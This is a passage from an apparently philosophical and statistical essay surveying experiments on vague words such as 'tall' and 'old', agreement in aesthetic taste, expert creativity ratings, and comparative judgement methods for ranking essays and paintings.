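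The new question may have caused confusion of its own. It is hard to believe that typical students think old age starts at 39, and one group's answers about height varied so much (a standard deviation of 68 cm) that some must have been absurd. A few students didn't answer or wrote that the questions made no sense. Serchuk and colleagues concluded that this kind of experiment can't reliably support any theory of vagueness. They also pointed out that the students may have understood "average height" loosely, in which case the similar gaps wouldn't show that people think of "tall" as having an exact boundary.

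The experiments give some reason to doubt that people have a particular number in mind. If the Canadian students had even a rough boundary for "old", changing the wording should not have moved it by 20 years.

### Tall and not tall

Both Fine and defenders of the epistemic view would call "he is tall and not tall" false even when the man is a borderline case. Under the simplest rules for degrees of truth, the sentence can be at most half true.

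Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 Canadian students a picture of five men in a police line-up, who seemed to be about 163, 170, 180, 188 and 198 cm tall. The students marked four sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". Nearly all of them (98.7 per cent) said that the tallest man was tall, and just as many said that it was false that the shortest man was. These are the percentages for the man of 180 cm:

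| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 |
| He is not tall | 25.0 | 67.1 | 7.9 |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7 | 40.8 | 14.5 |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9 | 42.1 | 3.9 |

More students accepted "he is tall and not tall" than rejected it. Students were also more willing to reject a sentence than to accept its opposite. While 67 per cent rejected "he is not tall", only 46 per cent accepted "he is tall". Caution, which Bonini and colleagues might suggest as the reason, doesn't explain these answers well. Few students chose "can't tell", the cautious option, and accepting an apparent contradiction isn't cautious.

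Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strong reading, which requires a man to be tall on every sharpening, and a weak one, which requires only one sharpening. Listeners normally choose the strong reading because it is more informative. A man of 180 cm is neither tall nor not tall on that reading, so they reject both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Nobody could be "tall and not tall" on the strong reading, so listeners interpret that phrase on the weak one, which fits him well.

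The proposed account explains the answers of the 11 students who accepted "he is tall and not tall" but rejected both halves. It works less well for the 19 who accepted the whole sentence but called one half true and the other false, because they should have rejected both halves too.

In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 American students seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. The circle was far from the square in the first pair and touching it in the last. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). Some rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and the others rated one of three variants.

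Just over half of the students (76) agreed most with the sentence somewhere in the middle of the series and less towards the ends. Only 14 gave every pair the lowest rating, as a person who rejects all contradictions would. Because students chose different pairs as the best fit, averaging the ratings for each pair hides how strongly many of them agreed. The average of each student's highest rating was 5.3, and more than half of the students gave at least one pair a 6 or 7. The highest average for any single pair was 4.1, for the third, but this figure is misleading as support for a degree theorist who thinks such sentences are half true.

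One of Ripley's variants helps test the contextualist idea that the standard for "near" changes partway through the sentence. If "near" worked like "now" in Stanley's example about Jack and Jill, students should have been less willing to accept "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses the word only once, but they accepted it just as readily. Ripley thinks a contextualist can still explain this if people evaluate the two halves separately and change their standard in between.

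"Is and isn't near" may also be an idiom for "is a borderline case". Ripley doubts this because people responded in much the same way to all four sentences, including "neither is nor isn't". It would be odd to have four idioms for one thing.

These results don't show that the sentences are true. The students may have understood them in a way that isn't contradictory, taken them literally and been wrong, or taken them literally and been right. Ripley defends the last view, but then has to explain why so many students didn't agree fully. In a later paper, Égré derives the results from a model in which people represent a man's height with some random error and compare it with a personal standard, which they can tighten or relax. If people answer in this way, their answers are compatible with several theories of truth.

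Someone reasoning with vague words needs to know where people accept contradictions more than why. In both experiments, people accepted them mostly for borderline cases. Few people are tempted to say that a man of 198 cm both is and isn't tall.

### Colours in different orders

When people move along a sorites series, their answers can depend on where they started. Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, showed people coloured squares that changed gradually from green to blue or from yellow to orange. They were looking for hysteresis, in which people keep using the first colour word for longer than they otherwise would. People would then call the same middle square "green" if they had started with the green squares and "blue" if they had started with the blue ones.

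In both tasks, people tended to switch early, so a middle square was more likely to seem blue to someone who had just been looking at green ones. This is the opposite of hysteresis, in which people keep applying the earlier word for longer. Serchuk and colleagues mention that Diana Raffman's data do show hysteresis, and that she used them to defend her contextualist theory.

Both results fit the general contextualist claim that the boundary of a vague word moves as people use it, although they differ on the direction. A supervaluationist can also explain them, by saying that order affects only the borderline squares, where neither answer is wrong. A psychologist might add that a bluish-green square looks bluer after a series of green ones, in which case the order changes how the square looks rather than what the word means.

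*Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* draws the bolder conclusion that if colours are what ordinary colour words name, and people's use of those words depends on the order in which they see the colours, then colours can't be physical or otherwise objective. This doesn't seem to follow. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in a hot bath, but the water still has a temperature. Order effects show that a single judgement of a middling case is unreliable, and the remedy is to vary the order and compare the results.

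### How far the pattern holds

The studies that asked about particular cases broadly support the view that people agree about the extremes and disagree about the middle. The pattern also holds within individuals, at least for categories like furniture, since the students changed their minds about the same items they disagreed on.

However, this result is partly due to how the experiments were designed. Alxatib and Pelletier chose one man who was very tall and one who was quite short. If all five men had been between 175 and 185 cm, participants would have agreed much less. The experiments therefore show that these words have clear cases, but not how many of the cases we meet in ordinary life are clear.

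All the participants in these studies of adults were university students, and different groups of students draw the line in different places. A man of 70 would be old by the average standard of the Canadian students who answered the original question, but not by that of the Italians. Égré adds that a person's own height affects whom she calls tall. Combining different groups widens the range of disputed cases, though nearly all of these people would probably still call a man of 95 old.

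The pattern may not extend to words of praise. Unlike "tall", "good" depends on several qualities, so two people who weigh them differently may disagree about an athlete whom neither finds borderline. McCloskey and Glucksberg's method can help distinguish these disagreements from borderline cases. If people contradict one another and also change their own answers, the athlete is probably a borderline case, but if each person gives the same answer every time, they are more likely to be using different standards.

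## How far people agree about beauty and creativity

Psychologists also ask people the same question twice to find out how much of the disagreement about beauty comes from lasting differences in taste.

### Splitting ratings into shared and private taste

Suppose Ann gives three paintings 6, 4 and 2 points for how much she likes them, and Ben gives the same paintings 5, 3 and 1. Ben is less generous, but they prefer the same paintings. If Ben had given them 1, 3 and 5, their tastes would have been opposite. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced a way to separate differences in generosity from differences in taste. Every participant rates every item twice, and a statistical model then divides up the variance of the ratings, a measure of how spread out they are.

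Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness. They did it again a week later. Half of the women used their own taste, and their ratings divided up as follows (the table leaves out a few very small parts):

| Part of the variance | What it reflects | Abstract art | Faces |
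|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | Some items get higher ratings from people in general | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Private taste | A person likes particular items more or less than others do | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Generosity | Some people give higher ratings to everything | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Error | A person's rating of the same item changes | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The private share is the private part divided by the sum of the private and shared parts. For abstract art this is 1.34 / (1.34 + 0.46), or 74 per cent, and for faces it is about 36 per cent. Also counting differences in generosity as private taste raises the figures to 79 and 44 per cent. Leder and colleagues summarise the result as about 75 per cent for abstract art and 40 per cent for faces.

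These percentages depend on the choice of items. If all the paintings are about equally appealing, viewers have little to agree about, and private taste looks more important than it would in a more varied set. Leder and colleagues guarded against this by choosing paintings that an earlier group had liked to different degrees. But they didn't include, say, figurative paintings by both masters and beginners. Most of the women were psychology students, and they knew little about art. So we can't conclude that taste in art generally is 75 per cent private.

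The other half of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate each item as people in general would. The private share for abstract art fell only from 74 to 68 per cent, so these women also disagreed widely about what other people like.

### Faces, landscapes, buildings and art

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared how far people agree in their taste for five kinds of picture. One way to measure agreement is to correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they show no such tendency. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the figures from the 2018 data and got 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes,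 0.40 for the insides of buildings, 0.38 for the outsides and 0.31 for artworks.

A correlation of 0.31 is low, but it still means that people tended to like what others liked. *Beautiful nature* (2018), the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' announcement of these results, therefore exaggerates when it says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite.

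Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone's daily life in similar ways, while buildings and artworks don't. Bruder and colleagues tested a similar idea with voices. They asked 62 people to rate 22 trained singers, who each sang the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias. People agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop. The researchers had expected the most agreement on lullabies, which are found all over the world, and the least on opera, which has a small audience. So a contrast between nature and culture doesn't explain all the differences in agreement.

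Some shared taste seems to depend on quite simple features. Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser (2026), in *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, had people continuously rate the appeal of either a nature documentary or *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of van Gogh. They built a model from features that a computer can measure in each frame, such as colourfulness and symmetry, and it partly predicted the ratings of viewers whose data they had not used to build it. A model based on one film also worked for the other. But a shared liking for colourful pictures would be a poor guide to artistic merit.

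Two people with different tastes may care about the same qualities to different degrees, or one may like what the other dislikes. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared these possibilities using ten datasets from about 20,000 people. Differences of degree were enough to explain most of the results for faces. For artworks, 28 per cent of raters leaned the opposite way from the population in their preference between abstract and figurative art. That proportion was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks, so the artworks alone don't determine it.

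Agreement matters for combining dimensions, because one artist dominates another only if everyone agrees which direction is better on each dimension. More skill in drawing may count in a painter's favour on every reasonable weighting, but being more abstract does not. A preference for abstract art is perhaps more like Hume's example of preferring Ovid to Horace. Someone who prefers abstract art can still think one abstract painter is much better than another.

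An average rating can also hide how people disagree. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, found two sets of four images with nearly the same average beauty rating, between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Most people gave middling ratings to a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house. A bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef tended to get either high or low ratings. Someone who saw only the averages might call all eight images mediocre, although many people found the second four beautiful.

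### Liking a work and judging it good

These studies mostly measure what people like or find beautiful, not what they think is good. The two can differ, as they could for Oliver, the Radiohead fan. Leder and colleagues told half their participants to go by their personal taste. Anyone who followed this instruction carefully would have ignored any beliefs about a painting's merit. The other half had to guess what people in general like, which isn't a question about merit either.

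Even the word "beautiful" can be unclear. Pombo and colleagues point out that someone rating beauty may report her own feeling or apply what she takes to be the art world's standards. To measure the feeling, the researchers asked people how much beauty they felt from the image "right now".

In an experiment published in 2011, the psychologists Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner paired 30 paintings by well-known abstract expressionists with similar-looking ones by children or animals, such as monkeys and elephants. For each pair, students said which painting they liked more and which was the better work of art. They chose the artists' paintings more often than chance would predict on both questions, even when the labels saying who painted each one were swapped. Art students liked the artists' paintings more often than other students did, but the two groups didn't differ in their judgements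 of quality. If the students without art training had only been asked which paintings they liked, we would have underestimated how far they agreed with the art students about quality.

### Expert judges without a definition

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile described the consensual assessment technique, a way to measure creativity without defining it. People make something, such as a collage or a poem, and experts in the field rate how creative each one is. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, list her main rules. The judges must work independently and without special training, each see the works in a different random order, and compare them with one another instead of with the masterpieces of the field. When researchers try a new kind of task, the judges should also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, to check that the creativity ratings don't just measure skill.

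The judges receive no definition of creativity. *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, quotes instructions in which the experimenter tells them, "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery". If people had to define a word before they could apply it consistently, the judges' ratings should have little in common.

Baer and colleagues tested this in 2004 with 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14). The 13 judges were writers, editors, creative writing teachers and psychologists who study creativity. They could sort the texts into three piles and then split each pile in two, which gave six levels. They never discussed their ratings. The reliability of their combined ratings was 0.94 for the stories, 0.96 for the narratives and 0.87 for the poems, where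 1 would be perfect.

Baer and colleagues think the figures were so high partly because the texts came from all kinds of schools and varied widely in creativity. Judges would probably agree less about stories that had all won prizes.

### Why an average is more reliable than one person

A reliability of 0.94 describes the average of all the judges' ratings, which can be very reliable even if any two judges agree only a little.

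Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.25. We can then treat 25 per cent of the variance in each person's ratings as coming from something they share, and the other 75 per cent as private taste and error. If we average ten people's ratings, the shared part stays at 25, but the rest shrinks to a tenth of its size, or 7.5, because one person's high rating offsets another's low one. The reliability of the average is therefore 25 / (25 + 7.5), or about 0.77.

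The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the average correlation between two of them:

reliability of the average = (*k* × *r*) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With ten raters and a correlation of 0.25, this is 2.5 / 3.25, or about 0.77 again. The average ratings of ten more people of the same kind would therefore correlate at about 0.77 with the first group's.

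In the experiment by Leder and colleagues, for example, two women's ratings of the abstract art correlated at only about 0.2, but the reliability of each group's average was 0.92, which is what the formula predicts for about 48 people. The experiment can therefore make taste look mostly private or make agreement look excellent, depending on which figure someone quotes.

Averaging several people's ratings can rank two works reliably when they are far apart in shared taste, but it helps much less when they are close. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve, that two people's ratings correlate at 0.25 as before, and that one painting is a standard deviation above the average in shared taste while another is a standard deviation below it. One person would rank the two in the order of shared taste about 79 per cent of the time, and the average of ten people's ratings would do so more than 99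 per cent of the time. If the gap were a tenth as large, one person would get the order right 53 per cent of the time and the average of ten 60 per cent.

We can also use the formula in reverse. For the poems in the 2004 study, a reliability of 0.87 from 13 judges implies an average correlation of about 0.34 between two judges. Baer and colleagues reported 0.66, but from only three randomly chosen pairs of judges, who probably agreed more than most.

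### Experts and novices

Experts are expensive and students are easy to find, so researchers have asked whether students could do the rating instead. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten published poets and 106 students rate 205 very short science-fiction poems that other college students had written in about ten minutes each. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) did the same with 203 short stories, using ten writers as the experts.

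| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the ten experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of all the students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reliability the students would have if there were only ten | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between the experts' and students' averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The students look as reliable as the experts only because there were so many of them. For the stories, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.55 between two experts but about 0.10 between two students.

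The result for the poems is more troubling, because random error can't explain why the poets and students agreed so little. Both averages were reliable, so they should have correlated at nearly 0.9 if the two groups had been judging the same quality. The students must have consistently rewarded something that the poets didn't. The students' data also contain some error, since their highest average for a poem was 6.88 on a scale that stopped at 6.

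Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the students came closer to the experts on stories because most of them had more experience of reading fiction than poetry. This explanation fits a study described by Cseh and Jeffries, in which ordinary people's ratings of films correlated very highly with those of critics, and the students who had seen the most films came closest. Hume would have expected this, since practice and comparison were two of his marks of a good judge.

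Experience may matter more for judging some qualities than others. Kaufman and colleagues mention an experiment in which Hekkert and van Wieringen had experts and interested non-experts rate student art. The two groups' ratings correlated for originality, but not for craftsmanship or overall quality.

Novices can agree closely with experts after brief training. In a study that Kaufman and colleagues describe, Dollinger and Shafran gave five people with a background in psychology a short training session before asking them to rate 20 drawings. Their ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of five artists. Perhaps the training helped them see what makes a drawing good, but it may only have taught them what artists approve of. A quick lesson could improve agreement whether the experts were more like physicists or more like priests, to use Alexander's analogies for taste. The study also had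 no untrained group, so we don't know how much difference the training made.

### Why reliable ratings may not be valid

Judges can agree and all be wrong, like readings from the 40-inch yardstick, so the high reliabilities Baer and colleagues found don't support their conclusion that the ratings were valid assessments of creativity. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't reveal a shared mistake, because it counts whatever the judges have in common as the thing we want to measure. If the judges share a prejudice, adding more judges who have it makes the ratings a more exact measurement of that prejudice.

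In the experiment with poems, the poets and the students both produced reliable averages, but these were so different that they can't both be good measures of the same quality. We can't tell from reliability alone which group to believe. The poets know more about poetry, which is a reason to believe them, but Kaufman and colleagues admit that it isn't conclusive. Experts can misunderstand the instructions, apply the wrong standards or have an agenda.

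Amabile avoided part of this problem by saying that a work is creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". It seems better to treat this agreement as evidence of creativity, which other evidence could outweigh, than as the definition. If it were the definition, suitable experts who agreed couldn't be wrong. Experts also sometimes change their minds about a work, and it would be strange to say that a poem became more creative fifty years after its author's death, though its text hadn't changed.

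Researchers also have to decide who the appropriate observers are, and Cseh and Jeffries show that these decisions have varied widely. One team required eight years of professional experience in product design, while another accepted three years of engineering coursework. The number of judges has ranged from two to 134. In one case each judge seems to have rated more than 3,500 responses, which would be tiring. If researchers can choose the judges, the scale and the statistical test as they go along, they may get high reliability partly by luck.

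Another criticism is that the usual statistic for agreement, Cronbach's alpha, can be perfect even when one judge's ratings are always two points higher than another's. That is reasonable for deciding which of two poems is more creative, but not enough for deciding whether a poem is creative at all, because one judge might say yes to most of the poems and the other no. The technique is designed for comparisons within one set of works, so even the top poem in a school sample may not be very creative by the standards of published poets.

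These results show that people who have no definition of "creative" don't necessarily use the word at random. The experts may still agree only because they share a fashion, perhaps learned from similar teachers.

### Whether people think judgements of beauty can be wrong

Philosophers since Hume have often assumed that ordinary people treat some judgements of beauty as correct and others as mistaken. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, tested this in 19 countries. They asked people to think of something they found very beautiful and imagine that someone disagreed. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues list the three possible answers in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*: one of you is correct and the other isn't, both of you are correct, or neither is, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here. Of 2,392 participants, only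 7 per cent chose the first answer.

The wording may have lowered this figure. Someone who says they "find" something beautiful seems to be talking about their own reaction, and Contesi and colleagues note that more people chose the first answer in later experiments that avoided the phrase. But an earlier French study by Cova and Nicolas Pain got similar results when it described disagreements between other people, including one about the *Mona Lisa*. The students in that study said that one side was wrong when the dispute was about who wrote a novel, so they understood the question.

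Contesi and colleagues reply that philosophers were mainly talking about how people behave. Someone may say that beauty is a matter of taste and then argue about a film for an hour or follow the advice of a critic she trusts. They compare her to people who sincerely reject racism but pass over job applicants with names that sound Black. Asking such people about their beliefs wouldn't reveal how they choose. But the behaviour has more than one possible explanation. Friends may argue about a film because they enjoy arguing, and a person can follow a critic because they usually like the same things.

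The survey is good evidence that most people, when asked directly, don't think a person who fails to see the beauty of their favourite thing is wrong. This is far from enough to show that questions about artistic merit have no answers. People can be mistaken about what their words commit them to. The survey questions were also about beauty, not about whether one artist was greater than another, and none involved a difference as large as the one in Hume's example. Someone who says that neither side is correct about a favourite sunset might answer differently if a friend claimed that Ogilby was as good a poet as Milton.

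## Ranking work by asking only which of two is better

Two judges can agree about which poem is more creative and still give the poems different ratings, because one judge is more generous than the other. Comparative judgement avoids this problem by showing each judge two works at a time and asking only which is better. A statistical model then turns many such answers into a scale.

### From handwriting to school essays

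Psychologists first used paired comparisons to study how people perceive physical things, such as weights. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale even for qualities with no corresponding physical quantity. He applied his method to the excellence of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022, *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*).

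Thurstone assumed that a thing makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. People will therefore sometimes prefer the worse of two handwriting samples if the two are nearly equal in quality, but almost never if they are far apart. The proportion of people who choose each sample shows how far apart the two are.

The method used to be slow because the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten works make 45 pairs, but 100 works make 4,950. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) explains that judges need to see only a fraction of the pairs, and that computers can now present them online. A common guideline is to collect ten comparisons for each work, or 1,000 for 100 works. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that this is generally enough. Companies in England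 now use the method on a large scale to assess schoolchildren's writing.

### How comparisons produce a scale

Most researchers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each work a strength:

probability that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose A beats B three times in four, and B beats C just as often. Then A is three times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C. If C's strength is 1, B's is 3 and A's is 9. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C 9 / (9 + 1) of the time, or nine times in ten, even if no judge has compared them.

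Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the strength as the work's score. C, B and A then score about 0, 1.1 and 2.2, and the formula becomes:

probability that A beats B = e^(*a* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

A computer program starts with rough scores based on wins and losses, then adjusts them until they make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. A work that has beaten strong opponents scores higher than one that has won just as often against weak opponents.

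Comparative judgement builds a scale from comparisons, so nobody has to define the quality or choose a unit first. The argument from measurement, by contrast, depended on the assumption that we can compare two writers only if we already have a way to measure both.

The intervals on this scale describe how judges choose. Jones and Davies say that these intervals have meaning, which would make the scale cardinal, but A's strength of 9 doesn't make A nine times as good as C. If more discerning judges preferred A to B nine times in ten instead of three times in four, the gap between the two works' scores would double, although neither work had changed. If every judge always preferred A, no finite gap would be large enough to fit their choices. The model can therefore measure how far apart two works are only if judges sometimes disagree, though the sceptic takes disagreement as a sign that there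 is nothing to measure.

The model also fails when majority preferences form a circle, because it places all the works on one line. Suppose three critics compare Rubens, Raphael and Titian using de Piles's scores, one caring only about composition, one about drawing and one about colour. The majority prefers Rubens to Raphael, Raphael to Titian, and Titian to Rubens, as in Condorcet's paradox. Each painter wins three of his six comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, although the critics split two to one.

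### Judging without a marking guide

*Measuring Conceptual Understanding* (Jones, Inglis and colleagues, 2013) tested the method on a quality that is hard to define. The researchers collected 25 answers to a question about putting fractions in order, which a teacher had given to pupils aged 12 to 15. Eight experts, most of them current or former teachers, each judged 50 pairs, choosing the answer that showed the better "conceptual understanding of fractions". They had no marking guide and could not call a tie.

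The scores had a reliability of 0.88, meaning that an estimated 88% of their variance didn't come from error. Jones and colleagues also split the experts into two groups of four, produced separate scores from each group's choices, and repeated this with other splits. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.87 on average.

Later research suggests that this result was not unusual. *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (Steedle and Ferrara, 2016) reviewed 16 exercises from 1998 to 2015, with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99. In the 101 datasets that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, median reliability was 0.91 by the usual index but 0.79 when they split the judges into two groups and compared their results. The second figure is too low, because each group supplies only half of the comparisons.

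Asking for comparisons doesn't guarantee agreement. In three of the datasets, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams or pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons for each item. Kinnear and colleagues suggest this is because people's tastes in food differ. Another possibility is that the products were too similar, since judges agree more when items vary widely.

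Marie-Josée Bisson, Jones, Inglis and Camilla Gilmore used the method in 2016 to assess university students' understanding of statistical ideas such as *p*-values. They argued that marking guides try to capture "the letter of a concept but risk losing the spirit". Judges who received no guidance did as well as judges who received some, so a definition wasn't necessary for consistent judgement.

### Whether the scores track the right quality

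Judges can share a mistake, so comparing the scores with something the judges didn't produce gives better evidence of validity than the judges' agreement does. Pollitt, who introduced the method to educational assessment in England, had asked what better evidence there could be than many judges agreeing that the same work is better.

Jones and colleagues compared the fractions scores with teachers' assessments of each pupil's general mathematical ability, and with how accurately the pupil had ordered the fractions. Ability predicted the scores, and adding accuracy didn't improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that the experts had judged the pupils' thinking and not just whether their answers were right. But the researchers analysed the pupils in groups of only 15 and 10, so they could easily have missed a real effect of accuracy. They also admitted that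 general mathematical ability is not the same as understanding fractions.

Judges may also reward good writing when they are supposed to be judging mathematics. In a 2020 study that Jones and Davies describe, Bisson and colleagues found that students' mathematics grades predicted their scores on an open-ended mathematics test, while their English grades did not. This is good evidence that the judges were not making that mistake. For children's writing, other researchers have checked whether older pupils tend to score higher.

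Not all such checks succeed. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reports that, in the studies Steedle and Ferrara summarised, correlations with other measures ranged from small and statistically insignificant to more than 0.9. High reliability in one study is therefore little evidence of validity in another.

Judges can also respond to features that shouldn't matter. *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022), a special issue of the Cambridge journal *Research Matters*, describes experiments in which researchers altered exam scripts and asked judges to compare them. The judges treated a question left blank as worse than a wrong answer, though neither shows knowledge that would earn a mark. Some judges couldn't compare whole scripts and went back to adding up marks, even after the researchers had told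 them not to.

Different groups of judges may value different things. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which pupils judging reports of a chemistry experiment valued correct facts most, while teachers valued scientific explanation. Both groups' scores were reliable (0.89 for the pupils and 0.87 for the teachers), as were those of the poets and students who rated poems for creativity. Judges from Britain, Sweden and the United States also valued different things in design portfolios.

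Some researchers discard the choices of a judge who often disagrees with the others. Kelly and colleagues object that this makes little sense if the scores get their authority from the combined views of experts. Leaving the judge out is reasonable if she was careless, but if she was careful and valued something else, removing her raises reliability by hiding a real difference of opinion.

Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, summarized their findings on validity and reliability in reply to Kelly and colleagues. Such findings can show that a particular panel judged well on a particular task, but not that any panel of experts would. Kelly and colleagues are also right that researchers often don't explain who counts as an expert.

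### Scores and pairs for the same paintings

To find out whether comparing produces more agreement than rating, the same people need to judge the same works in both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists judged each group. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs from the same group on the same five criteria, and could call a pair a tie.

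Zhao and colleagues then turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how closely the five rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.795 when the experts compared pairs and 0.697 when they gave scores. It was higher for pairs in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

This comparison favours pairs in one way, because each expert answered 3,060 questions about pairs but gave only 250 scores. To make it fairer, the researchers also used the scores to work out which painting each expert would have chosen in each of the 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42 per cent of the actual comparisons, but on only 29 per cent of those worked out from scores. Part of the remaining difference may come from the five-point scale, because an expert using it has to give many paintings the same score even if she can see a difference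 between them.

Comparing pairs seems to have helped most where the criteria were least clear. The table shows the average increase in agreement for each criterion. Zhao and colleagues calculated these figures differently from the overall ones, so only their order is worth comparing.

| Criterion | Increase in agreement with pairs |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.275 |
| Artistic conception | 0.258 |
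| Composition | 0.206 |
| Brush technique | 0.194 |
| Colour | 0.181 |

We would expect this if experts can recognise the better of two paintings without having a clear idea of what deserves a 4. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five criteria and nobody measured how clear each one was. The experts had also seen every painting before they started comparing pairs.

The experts' agreement was high partly because the researchers had deliberately included good, middling and poor paintings. Each expert was also fairly consistent, giving the same answer between 78 and 93 per cent of the time when a pair came up again. Fewer than 5 per cent of any expert's choices among three paintings were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, so it was reasonable to model each expert's judgements by placing the paintings along a single line.

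Comparing works in pairs can remove differences in how people use a rating scale, but not differences in taste. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers and other creative workers to judge AI-made images, videos and web pages, both in pairs and with ratings. Their ratings agreed more on whether a work followed its instructions than on its visual appeal. If someone says only which of two designs she prefers, we can't tell which of these qualities decided it.

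Comparisons can show which of 50 paintings is the best, but not whether it is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose some paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on, and used them as fixed points for the rest of the scale. Schools can do something similar by including essays that already have grades among those being compared.

### Why reported reliability can be too high

Some systems use earlier results to choose each new pair, so that judges mostly compare works of similar quality. This method, called adaptive comparative judgement, is meant to save time by skipping comparisons with an obvious winner. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

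Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed with simulations that an adaptive system can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. If judges toss a coin for every pair, some essays will win their first few comparisons by luck, and the system will then pair them with other lucky essays. They are seldom compared with the unlucky ones again, so few later results can show that the early wins meant nothing. The model also treats each further win as a win against a strong opponent. The scores spread out, and the reliability index counts this spread as real differences in quality.

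Real data show the same tendency. Among exercises with similar numbers of comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 for adaptive exercises and 0.85 for the others. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led one company to make its system less adaptive and another to stop investigating an adaptive system. The fractions study also used adaptive pairing, so its figure of 0.88 may be too high.

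The simplest remedy is to choose pairs at random, as Jones and Davies recommend. Researchers can also have two separate groups of judges compare the works, then check whether the two groups' scores match.

### What the comparisons cost

Comparing two works is often quicker than marking one, but each work has to appear in many pairs. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours giving scores and 108 hours comparing pairs. Walland and Benton measured the time taken to judge English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Their fifteen examiners took less than four minutes per pair, compared with about nine minutes to mark an essay with the usual detailed guide. They also tried a simpler method, in which examiners independently placed each essay in a broad level for content and another for accuracy. Five examiners judged each essay, and Walland and Benton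 repeatedly picked three of the five sets of marks at random to estimate how well three examiners would do. They checked the results by correlating them with the pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual marking by one examiner | 149 | Not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Pairs, 10 comparisons per essay | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
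| Pairs, about 19 comparisons per essay | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Broad levels, three examiners | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The methods used different sets of essays and different measures of reliability, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, using broad levels was nearly as reliable as making 19 comparisons per essay and took less than a third of the time. This suggests that much of the benefit of comparative judgement comes from combining several people's opinions.

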